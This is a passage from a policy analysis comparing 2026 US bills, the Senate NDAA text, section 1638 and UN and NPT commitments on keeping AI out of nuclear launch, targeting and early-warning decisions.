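The policy made gaps in the law more important. A company can write limits into a contract, such as a ban on using its model to choose targets. If every vendor must accept every lawful use, those limits disappear, leaving only the law and the Pentagon's own rules. The law on AI in nuclear command consisted mainly of section 1638, which does not restrict AI in warning or advice and carries no penalty.

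Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its AI in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that the Pentagon ended the contract, designated the company a supply chain risk and told all federal agencies to cut ties with it. Anthropic sued over the designation.

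The Pentagon said its existing guidelines already ruled out the uses Anthropic feared. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wanted the limits in law. "We have really no guidelines for you all, really no law," she told officials at an Armed Services hearing, according to a report carried by Newswav. She overlooked section 1638, but she was right that no statute on the subject was binding. She blamed Congress for the lack of rules and argued that if it had acted earlier, the quarrel with Anthropic might never have happened.

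The Pentagon replied that it already complied with the limits in her bill, and senior officers had responded similarly to Representative Ted Lieu's amendment in 2023. If the Pentagon does already comply, her bill would matter mainly under later officials.

President Trump, by contrast, issued an order on 2 June to deploy AI quickly against every kind of threat to the country, Defense One (2026) reported. Three days later he signed the memorandum that ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues add that the memorandum gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their procurement so they could bring in the most advanced models quickly.

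The defence law for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons for it. The following year's law requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Neither law lets Congress block a change, so members who wanted to keep part of the old directive had to put it into a statute. Several of the 2026 bills copy long passages from the old directive.

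### Slotkin's ban on executing a launch

Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* on 17 March. It prohibits the Department of Defense from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The bill also restricts domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, the two subjects of the Anthropic dispute.

The defence secretary could waive the limit on autonomous weapons for a year at a time, but could not waive the nuclear ban. To issue a waiver, the secretary would have to certify that national security required it and that the system was no more likely than trained people doing the same job to depart from a commander's intent.

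Senator Slotkin's office explains the ban by arguing that only the commander in chief should decide to launch. But the bill's wording covers the execution of a launch, which comes after the decision. Suppose a program judged that an attack was under way, decided to retaliate and ordered a launch, and human crews then turned their keys. The ban would arguably not apply because people executed the launch, even though a machine made the decision Slotkin wants to keep for the president. The launch would still violate the rule, which predates the bill, that only the president can order one.

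The word "execution" could also cover more than she intended. Pentagon lawyers would have to decide whether software that helps officers write, send or check a launch order counts as executing a launch. The bill does not require them to tell Congress what they decide.

### Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat who sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June. It would ban using AI to execute a launch or detonation, in nearly the same words as Slotkin's bill. It would also ban using AI "for the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon".

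The targeting ban applies in peacetime as well as in war, so it covers war plans no matter how long planners have to check the AI's choices. On this point, Gillibrand sides with Kimball against Lin.

Section 3 of the bill appears to contradict the ban in section 6. It lists "high-consequence" uses of AI that a senior official must approve before deployment, and the first is AI used to select nuclear targets or execute a nuclear launch. Section 6 forbids those same uses. The natural reading is that an official cannot approve something the law prohibits. *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), from the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, supports that reading, since it describes a ban on using AI "to target or launch" nuclear weapons. But a Pentagon lawyer who wanted to keep a targeting tool could argue that Congress would not set up an approval process for something it never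 allowed. Deleting the item from section 3 would remove the basis for that argument.

The approval process may affect nuclear command more than the ban does. The bill's definition of high-consequence uses explicitly includes nuclear command, control and communications, so it could cover software that assesses missile warnings. An official of at least under secretary rank, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested the software realistically, recorded its known failure modes, given operators a way to override it and prepared for its failure.

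The Pentagon would then have to notify both armed services committees 15 days before first deploying that category of AI, and name the people accountable for it. In extraordinary circumstances it could wait until 48 hours after deployment. Section 1638 has no such requirement. The bill's weak point is the defence secretary's discretion over which further uses to designate. He would have to include nuclear targeting and launch, but not nuclear command as a whole, so he could leave out warning software.

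Gillibrand's bill also comes close to requiring meaningful human control for the uses that officials approve. The accountable person must have the authority and practical ability to override the software, and the information needed to understand its main recommendations "to the extent technically feasible". Advanced models are so opaque that this qualification could leave the person without much of that information. The bill does not expressly require that the person have enough time.

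Her bill could also give legislators evidence they have lacked. The witnesses before the House of Lords committee warned about poisoned data in 2023 but cited no cases. The bill would require companies that supply the most capable models to report data poisoning within 72 hours of discovering it, and the Pentagon would have to tell the armed services committees within a week of receiving the report. The public might not hear of these cases, because the Pentagon could protect classified details.

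Responsible Statecraft quotes a critic named González, who called it misleading to suggest that the proposed legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. This criticism is fair to Gillibrand's rules for conventional weapons, which have several exceptions and a procedure for asking Congress to authorise more systems, but less fair to her nuclear clause, which has no exceptions and no such procedure.

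### Schiff's clause and its exceptions

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, on 8 June. The bill is mostly about conventional autonomous weapons, and its nuclear clause is in a list of banned uses of AI that otherwise deals with personal data and surveillance.

That clause forbids any use of AI that removes a human from the chain of decision-making for "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President", including decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The wording follows the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so it restores "informing", which negotiators dropped from section 1638, and makes it binding. The ban covers the "outcome" of using AI as well as the intent, so an official could violate it without meaning to remove anyone.

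This is the only nuclear clause in the four bills that expressly covers the advice a president receives, but Schiff's exceptions may remove most of that coverage. Section 10 exempts unarmed platforms and "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from the list of banned uses. Those exemptions could cover a warning satellite, which is unarmed, and the software that analyses its data, which is not a weapon.

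Schiff probably did not mean the exceptions to work this way. Surveillance software is not a weapon either, so a literal reading would also undo most of the bill's bans on using AI to profile and track people. A sensible reader would apply the exceptions only to the bill's rules for designing and reviewing weapons, but section 10 expressly extends them to section 7, which contains the bans. An official who wanted to automate missile warning could cite that wording. Removing "and 7" from a few sentences would solve the problem.

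The meaning of removing "a human" is also unclear. If software replaces nine of ten analysts and the tenth approves its report, a strict reader would count nine removals, while a looser reader would say a human is still in the chain. The looser reading could leave the president depending on one tired analyst who has learned that the software is usually right.

Schiff suggests one remedy for this. Under his proposal, when the Pentagon tests weapons that use AI, it may check whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation. Such a test would measure automation bias in the people who would use the system, which none of the published experiments on nuclear escalation has done. But the test is optional and applies only to weapons, so it would not cover a separate warning program.

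Schiff's bill would require more reporting than Slotkin's. Every six months, the Pentagon would have to report its significant uses of AI and list each system in service that it could not certify as compliant. It would also have to review existing autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and stop using any it could not certify. The bans would also apply to other agencies when the Pentagon shared its AI systems or their products with them.

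### Coons and Reed, and Kelly's part

Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (S. 4707) on the same day as Schiff's bill. Coons is the senior Democrat on defence spending, and Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. Coons's office linked the bill to the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist" AI companies that insisted on safeguards (*Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026).

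The bill opens with a policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" under rigorous human oversight. It then forbids the defence secretary from using either "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon".

The Coons and Reed wording would forbid a machine from deciding to launch, a step that Slotkin's bill leaves open. Unlike Slotkin's bill, it would not prevent AI from carrying out a decision the president had made. Because it includes the word "autonomy", it would also cover an automatic launcher built from simple switches. The other three bills might not cover such a launcher, since they refer only to artificial intelligence.

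Much of what the bill would forbid depends on the word "for". A program that recommends a nuclear strike is arguably used for the decision, even if the president makes it. But *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, a one-page summary by Coons and Reed (2026), describes a ban on AI "making the decision", which suggests that they would allow advice. The bill would therefore probably not keep AI out of the president's briefing.

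The Coons and Reed bill, like Schiff's, lists systems that are not weapons among its exceptions. But its exceptions apply only to the oversight rules, so they do not weaken the nuclear ban. The drawback is that warning software might be exempt from the bill's requirements for review before development and before use. The only qualification to the ban is the phrase "except as may be provided in another statute". Congress can always change a law, so the phrase would matter mainly if another statute allowed the banned use in general terms.

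The four bills bind the Pentagon, the defence secretary or, in Schiff's bill, AI systems connected with the department, but none clearly binds the president. Their wording covers the war room and Strategic Command, but not a president who asks a commercial chatbot for advice.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, also introduced a bill, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia introduced a similar one in the House. *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, from Kelly's office, describes legal requirements for keeping human judgement and accountability over the use of force by autonomous weapons. It presents the bill as covering the use of force in general. Kelly influenced the nuclear question through the defence bill.

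Kelly paired it with another bill, sponsored with the Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, that would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the skills of its personnel. This matters for missile warning because officers can work without the software, as Lin recommends, only if they can still read the sensor data themselves.

The table compares the nuclear clauses of the other four bills.

| Sponsor and bill | Who is bound | Forbidden use | Exceptions to the nuclear ban | Reports to Congress |
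|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, S. 4113 | Defense Department | AI to execute a launch or detonation | None | None on nuclear uses |
| Gillibrand, S. 4656 | Defense Department | AI to select nuclear targets, or to execute a launch or detonation | None, though defensive cyber tools remain lawful | Notice before deploying high-consequence AI, and a yearly briefing |
| Schiff, S. 4697 | Defense Department, and agencies with which it shares AI | AI that removes a human from informing or executing the president's decisions | Cyber tools, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons | Every six months, on AI use and non-compliant systems |
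| Coons and Reed, S. 4707 | Defence secretary | AI or autonomy for the decision to launch | Anything another statute permits | Yearly until 2037 |

The 2023 bill would have barred spending, so the Antideficiency Act and its penalties would have applied. The 2026 nuclear clauses bar the use itself and do not mention money. They are still stronger than section 1638, because "may not" gives a government lawyer a clear reason to say no. But like the 2023 bill, they ban using a forbidden system and not developing or buying one. Gillibrand's separate ban on autonomous weapons avoids this gap by covering developing, buying and fielding them as well as using them.

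### What the Senate committee adopted

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the NDAA on 10 June. Liang reports that the draft's provisions on autonomous weapons and AI largely follow the Coons–Reed bill and take substantial portions from the bills by Kelly and Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the provisions as part of the base text, the draft that members work from. In 2023, by contrast, the Senate bill on autonomous nuclear launch had no Republican sponsors at first. Republicans may have found the new provisions easier to accept because they also direct the Pentagon to use as much AI as it can.

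The nuclear clause prohibits the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Most of the wording comes from Coons and Reed's bill, but "detonation" appears only in Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills. The addition is useful because nuclear bombs are dropped from aircraft rather than launched. Slotkin had told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, that she expected her bill to go into the base text. The committee adopted her idea of a nuclear ban, but the clause covers the decision and not its execution.

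The committee also left out Gillibrand's ban on AI for nuclear targeting. Liang presents the clause as something that Markey, Lieu and their partners had sought in 2023, but their bill also covered target selection. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the measure "essentially bans" using AI to launch nuclear weapons, but the text would allow AI to perform many of the steps between the president's decision and the launch.

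For other weapons, the committee would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from Directive 3000.09. Systems would also have to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) credits that provision to Kelly. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would keep records of the data and logic a system used to select targets.

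These rules would not be a good substitute for the nuclear ban. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require a person to control the weapon by hand. A person can assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. A president who switched on a dead hand during a crisis could claim to have met that standard.

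The committee would also require the Pentagon to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the record covered warning software, it could show how often a tool had reported an attack that was not happening and whether officers had noticed the error. The Pentagon's testing office would have to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. But the administration asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, which would make the new duty hard to carry out.

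### The House version and the unfinished law

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 5 June, the day President Trump signed his memorandum. According to Liang, the House version requires the Pentagon to update the directive on autonomous weapons and consider many of the issues in the Senate text, but it is less detailed and leaves more to the department. Trump had separately ordered a rewrite of the directive, so the House text would mainly influence what officials considered during that rewrite. Liang mentions no House ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions.

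In 2024 the chambers' positions were reversed, and negotiators weakened the House's sentence on nuclear decisions into section 1638. If negotiators followed the same pattern this time, they would keep the Senate's subject but soften its wording, perhaps by changing "may not" to "should not". Congress would then have a second statement of policy on a step that section 1638 already covers.

The wider negotiations do not clearly favour either side. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found that members of both chambers were trying to check the Pentagon's power over policy after disputes over the war with Iran and the firing of senior officers. She also found the Senate more willing to require reports and restrict officials' travel, while the House leaned towards helping industry. The AI provisions fit this difference between the chambers well.

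In the summer, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate rules would win final passage. This was still undecided on 22 October 2026, when the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urged Congress to include strong limits in the NDAA. It is unclear whether the two chambers had agreed on a final text by December, or whether that text included the nuclear ban. Until a president signs such a law, section 1638 remains the only American statute specifically about AI and the use of nuclear weapons.

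### Four systems under four texts

The practical differences are easier to see with imaginary systems.

- **Automatic launch.** A machine detects nuclear explosions, loses contact with the country's leaders and fires missiles at targets that officers programmed in advance.
- **Ranked target options.** A model reviews 30 strike plans during an attack, shows the president the three it rates highest and ranks them.
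- **Attack assessment.** A program combines satellite and radar data and reports high confidence that missiles are on their way.
- **Transmission.** Officers authenticate the president's order, and software finds a working route through a damaged network to the crews, who check it and turn their keys.

The table applies the 2023 bill, section 1638, Gillibrand's bill and the Senate committee text to each. The entries are inferences from the wording.

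| System | 2023 bill | Section 1638 | Gillibrand's bill | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic launch | Probably forbidden, though it may not "select" targets fixed in advance | Contrary to policy because no person acts, but no penalty | Forbidden if it uses AI, because it executes a launch | Forbidden, because a machine decides when to launch |
| Ranked target options | Probably allowed, because the president approves the targets | Allowed, because it comes before the president's decision | Probably forbidden, because the model discards 27 plans | Probably allowed, because the president still decides |
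| Attack assessment | Allowed, because it is not a weapons system | Allowed, because it comes before the president's decision | Allowed, but needs senior approval if the secretary designates it | Probably allowed, because it informs the decision without making it |
| Transmission | Allowed, because people decide and crews launch | Unclear, because it could weaken checks or replace a human action | Unclear, because sending an order may be part of executing a launch | Allowed, because the president has already decided |

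All four texts oppose automatic launch, but under the Senate committee text a president could argue that he made the decision to launch when he switched the machine on, much as President Eisenhower gave some commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons. The better view is that the machine would still decide whether the conditions for launching had been met, and it could be wrong. Gillibrand's wording avoids the argument by forbidding AI to execute the launch, whoever made the decision.

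Because the committee left out Gillibrand's targeting ban, its text would let a model rank 30 plans and hide 27 of them from a president with seven minutes to decide. He would still count as the person who made the decision. Gillibrand's bill probably forbids this, though a Pentagon lawyer could argue that recommending a target is different from selecting one, since the bill elsewhere treats "target recommendation" for lethal operations as a use that officials can approve. That argument is weak here because the president cannot choose a plan he never sees, but it would be stronger if the model ranked all 30 plans and hid none.

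For transmitting orders, section 1638's narrower wording may be more sensible than Gillibrand's ban. Software that finds a working radio link takes no decision away from anyone, and it could help an order to stop firing get through. Gillibrand's ban might prevent the Pentagon from using it. Section 1638 would allow the software if it only carried a message that officers had authenticated and sent, but might not if it sent the message without them or replaced them in checking that the order was genuine.

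None of the four texts forbids using AI for attack assessment. If a false alarm like the one in 1979 led a president to order a launch, the decision would count as the president's under every text in the table. Only Gillibrand's bill might have made a difference beforehand, by requiring someone to test the software and write down how it could fail.

Congress could easily close the gaps in the launch clauses by forbidding the use of AI or autonomy to decide on or execute a nuclear launch, while exempting software that only carries an order people have authenticated. Attack assessment needs a different rule, because many critics accept that AI could help there. For example, Congress could require an officer to compare the satellite and radar data without using the software's assessment before anyone tells the president that an attack is under way. This would use up some of the time the software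 saves, so officials who want faster warning may resist it.

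## Other parliaments and the international agreements legislators ask for

No national law can stop another country from letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. Legislators who worry about that have to seek international agreements, as the House of Lords committee did when it called for a prohibition. Governments have so far made a few short, non-binding promises to keep people in control. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, which is also non-binding, but six of the nine nuclear-armed states had voted against it in committee.

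### Legislators outside Britain and the United States

A parliament in a country without nuclear weapons has no launch procedure to oversee, but it can question ministers about the country's UN votes and set conditions on what allies do on its territory. Spain's parliament has set such a condition. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of a UN debate, a Spanish diplomat said that Spain has barred nuclear weapons from its soil since 1976. Parliament reaffirmed the ban when it took up NATO membership in 1981, and voters approved it in an advisory referendum in March 1986.

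The Spanish ban does not concern AI, but legislators could use the same power to address AI risks. If their country hosts a radar that feeds an ally's missile warning system, they could ask the ally to promise that an officer will assess the data before anyone reports an attack to the ally's leader. The ally might refuse or move the radar, so legislators would have the most leverage where the site is hard to replace.

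A French law of January 2010 compensates victims of the country's nuclear tests, and France had just expanded it in late 2026, according to a campaigner in Head Topics' *UN nuclear ban conference urges human control of weapons*. Parliaments can take up compensation more easily than command systems because victims can describe their experiences in public, unlike the officers who run warning systems.

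An Indian legislator has spoken about AI in nuclear command, though not in parliament. Manish Tewari, a Congress party MP, delivered India's statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, on 19 October 2026. He acknowledged that such uses of AI raise "real questions" and said that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as reported in The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with*. Because Tewari was speaking for India, his remark about human decisions is government policy, and members of the Indian parliament can ask ministers what it means in practice.

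The statement is narrower than some coverage suggested. The headline of News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) refers broadly to AI controls, but the words quoted in the article cover only the decision to use a weapon, not warning, advice or the transmission of orders. Tewari also said India was ready to turn two other promises into international law: never to use nuclear weapons first, and never to use them against states that have none. Neither news report mentions a similar offer on AI.

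Legislators from different countries also meet in bodies of their own. National parliaments belong to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, and legislators from NATO countries sit in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, which is separate from NATO itself. Parliamentarians for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament is a network of individual members. Resolutions passed by these groups bind neither governments nor the parliaments whose members voted for them.

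Such a resolution is useful mainly for its wording. A member can put an agreed sentence to a minister as a written question or move it as an amendment to a defence bill. Members in several countries can also ask the same question at the same time and compare the replies. If the French government had already said whether people must assess a missile warning, a British minister would find it harder to defend declining to answer.

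### What the nuclear powers have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear weapons. The preamble to UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes these words and describes the commitment as long-standing French and British policy.

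Britain's commitment abroad goes further than the human political control that ministers usually promise Parliament, because the word "informing" appears to cover the facts a prime minister relies on. Since the wording is public, a minister could hardly cite secrecy to avoid saying whether the commitment still applies. An MP could then ask whether it covers the assessment of a missile warning.

The resolution cites the United States separately, for a narrower promise it made with China. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The resolution does not explain why the United States is missing from the sentence about France and Britain, but it may be because Biden had left office by the time diplomats drafted the resolution.

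The 2024 statement matters because China joined it, but it covers only one step. Because the quoted sentence does not specify what "control" requires, a leader who merely approved a machine's recommendation could still claim to have kept the promise.

| Text | Who accepted it | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| Joint pledge, 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision |
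| Joint statement, November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | 118 states | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |
| Statement to the First Committee, October 2026 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Declaration by parties to the nuclear ban treaty, December 2026 | 75 states, none with nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons |

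Five nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people must make the decision. Russia, Israel and North Korea have accepted none of these five texts.

American law is also narrower than the commitment to human involvement that the United States has made to its allies and rivals, because Section 1638 leaves out the word "informing". A member of Congress who wanted to restore the word could argue that this would only write an existing international commitment into law.

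### The General Assembly's vote

Mexico led the work on the resolution and began consultations in July 2025. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta also sponsored the draft, according to the UN General Assembly catalogue, and other states, including Brazil, joined later. When Mexico presented the draft to the First Committee on 30 October, its representative stressed that the resolution would cost the UN nothing and create no new process. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command.

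The Assembly asks for action in the resolution's four operative paragraphs. In the first, it "demands" that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons no longer exist. The Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters, though.

In the second paragraph, it urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems will stay under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to explain to other governments, voluntarily and as far as national security allows, how they carry out these policies. Diplomats normally use "nuclear-weapon states" for the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. On that reading, the request does not cover India, Pakistan,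 Israel or North Korea, though the demand in the first paragraph is not limited to the five.

The third paragraph calls for common understandings and measures to build confidence, and the fourth puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year.

The Assembly's resolution allows states to use AI anywhere in nuclear command as long as people oversee it, whereas the House of Lords committee wanted a ban. In the preamble, governments expressed concern about shortened response times, automation bias and false AI outputs, which are the main dangers in early warning. But the operative paragraphs do not require that a leader have accurate information or enough time to decide.

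The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. On 1 December the full UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. All nuclear weapons states opposed it or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

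Bjertén and Varella point out that some allies of the nuclear powers also opposed the text or abstained. Australia, a close American ally, voted for it. Its representative thought the resolution would show that other countries expect human control of the decision and more openness about nuclear policy. The representative also wanted more balance, including some mention of how AI might reduce nuclear risk, and encouraged Mexico to keep talking to the nuclear-weapon states, since they manage the danger. Legislators in an allied country that abstained could ask their ministers why Australia's reasoning did not persuade them.

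### The opponents' reasons

All nine nuclear-armed states spoke in the committee's debate on 30 October, but only Russia explained its position on this resolution. The Russian delegate said it was counterproductive to separate the nuclear uses of AI from the wider strategic balance, and that such sensitive matters belonged mainly in talks among nuclear-armed states. He also called the text premature because governments have not agreed what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, which he said would make any commitment speculative and open to conflicting interpretations.

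He was right about the definitions. The American and Chinese governments could disagree completely about what human control requires and still both be satisfied with their 2024 statement. But this is a reason to negotiate definitions, and the resolution's third paragraph asks governments to develop common understandings. The Russian delegate also did not propose talks among the nuclear-armed states in that speech.

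Russia's other votes suggest that its objection goes beyond the wording of one resolution. It also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted by 167 to 5. According to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, but Russian opposition weakened the outcome. The talks did not cover nuclear command.

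The United States did explain its vote against the broader resolution, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (quoted by Klare). According to Bjertén and Varella, the American delegation considered trying to settle the future of AI at the UN a gross violation of national sovereignty. An administration with that view would probably oppose a nuclear text too, but neither statement was about nuclear command.

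British and French opposition is harder to explain, because the resolution quotes their own policy with approval. They do not seem to object to every UN text on military AI, since the United Nations lists neither country among the five opponents or five abstainers in the Assembly's vote on that subject. They may have objected because the resolution covers the entire command system, while their 2022 promise covers actions critical to a decision. They may also have objected to publishing how they put their policies into practice, which British ministers refuse to discuss even with Parliament.

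British ministers have told Parliament that they encourage other nuclear states to commit to human control of nuclear weapons. An MP could ask why Britain voted against a resolution demanding such control, and what changes to the wording would allow Britain to vote for it. Ministers could answer both questions without revealing anything about Britain's equipment.

China was not among the eight opponents in committee, so it apparently abstained. Speaking the same day about a different resolution, its delegate argued that openness about nuclear forces should be voluntary and that no uniform standard could suit countries with such different arsenals. Chinese officials may therefore have been reluctant to endorse this resolution's call to publish nuclear doctrine, even though it leaves part of that to each state's discretion.

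These votes do not show what software Russia or China uses. A country might oppose the resolution to keep its options open even if it has no AI in its nuclear forces, or support human control in public while using a great deal of AI in them. James Johnson told the Lords that both Russia and China seemed to be adding AI quickly, but he gave no example.

### The review conference of 2026

Christopher King had suggested to the Lords that the five nuclear-weapon states might commit themselves to human control at the NPT's 2026 review conference. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, Britain and the United States jointly said on 31 October that the treaty was the foundation for a world without nuclear weapons and that they wanted the conference to succeed.

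The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reached no agreement on AI. About 130 states met from 28 April to 22 May, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026). These conferences adopt a final document by consensus, so one country can block it. On the last day the president, Ambassador Do Hung Viet, withheld the document because he could not resolve the disputes over Iran's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli war on Iran. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* reports that this was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document.

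Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports diplomats' description of the final dispute. The United States insisted on language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept it and complained that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear facilities had been removed.

A compromise on Iran would not have produced an agreement on AI. InDepthNews reported that negotiators had already removed the language on AI in nuclear command from the draft, and that only Russia had opposed it in earlier versions. If that is correct, the United States, Britain, France and China had been willing to allow some wording on AI in the NPT negotiations months after withholding their support in the General Assembly. They may have found the NPT wording easier to accept, or they may have said nothing because they expected Russia to block it.

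Mexico could pass a text in the General Assembly without the agreement of the governments that own the weapons, but the review conference needed their agreement and produced no text. Even a success there would have left out four nuclear-armed states, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal.

WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the 75 members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons agreed to call on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. The members warned that AI and other new technologies in command and early-warning systems could raise nuclear risks. Another 26 countries that have signed but not ratified the treaty attended, along with 46 observers, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

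Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced nuclear powers anyway. She pointed to the expansion of the French compensation law that week and to a new British inquiry into nuclear test veterans. The timing alone does not show that the conference caused either development. Both concern harm from past tests, so they are not evidence that the conference's appeal on AI will affect any country's command system.

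### Whether an unverified promise can reduce risk

The main objection to any international limit on AI in nuclear command is that nobody could check compliance. Johnson told the Lords that inspectors cannot see software from outside a weapon. Access to the computers would help only a little, because a government could load different software after the inspectors left. Inspectors could watch a launch crew turn its keys, but this would not prove that a machine could not launch the missiles another way.

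King answered that even a non-binding agreement could lower the risk if all nuclear-armed states accepted it. Whether he was right depends on what each state would gain by cheating.

Suppose that a state which lets a machine decide to launch has a one in 1,000 chance each year of starting a nuclear war by mistake (these numbers are invented). If two rivals both do this, the combined chance is about two in 1,000. If both promise to stop but one secretly carries on, the chance falls to about one in 1,000. Both the honest state and the cheat are safer than before, because a mistaken launch by either would probably destroy both.

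Under a limit on the number of missiles, a state that complies while its rival secretly builds more may end up weaker. But a state that complies with a ban on automatic launch gives up very little if its submarines can still retaliate. Ministers could therefore accept an unverified ban on automatic launch even if they expected Russia to cheat.

Governments also have less reason to cheat than it might seem, because an automatic system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. A government that wanted one for deterrence would have to reveal it and openly break its promise. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter, its "dead hand", secret for years, so governments evidently can want such a system for other reasons, such as reassuring their own commanders that retaliation would follow.

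The calculation is different for early warning, where software that combines radar and satellite data might catch false alarms that officers would miss. An honest state that gave up the software could become more likely to launch by mistake, so an agreement might increase the total risk even if everyone complied. If the software worked well, a rival would also have a stronger reason to keep using it in secret. An unverified promise is therefore less useful for early warning, where AI is most attractive, than for the step that hardly any government wants to automate.

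General declarations have a discouraging record. In January 2022 the five nuclear-weapon states jointly affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and within days President Putin put Russian nuclear forces on higher alert. Russia could deny having broken the declaration because it did not commit any of the five to specific actions. A commitment to "human control" is similarly weak until governments say what it requires.

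A more specific promise would be easier to enforce, even without inspectors. Governments could agree, for example, that an officer must check the raw sensor data before a leader hears of an attack. Officers would know whether their command followed the rule, and some might report a breach to a legislature or a newspaper. Enforcement through such reports would be much weaker in Russia and China than in Britain or the United States, and it could be slow everywhere, as the long secrecy around the Furtherance orders shows.

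Promises can also influence the government that makes them, whatever its rivals do. Section 1638 started from the 2022 posture review and did not depend on knowing what software Russia used. But legislators might take a vague promise as proof that the problem has gone away and stop asking about warning and advice.

The Indian think tank ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the General Assembly's resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. RSIS is more hopeful and sees the resolution as a way to continue talks about the human role in nuclear command. The resolution will justify that hope only if nuclear-armed states use those talks to say which steps a person must carry out, since further debate among countries without nuclear command systems would add little.

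Researchers could also do more on verification. In October 2025 Brazil and Norway asked the First Committee to create a group of scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, with a first meeting in 2027. France supported the proposal. Russia opposed it and said it would not take part, because it saw no point in designing inspections before anyone had negotiated a treaty. The group would study disarmament rather than software, but its methods for inspecting secret facilities might help verify physical safeguards, such as the separation of warning computers from launch controls.

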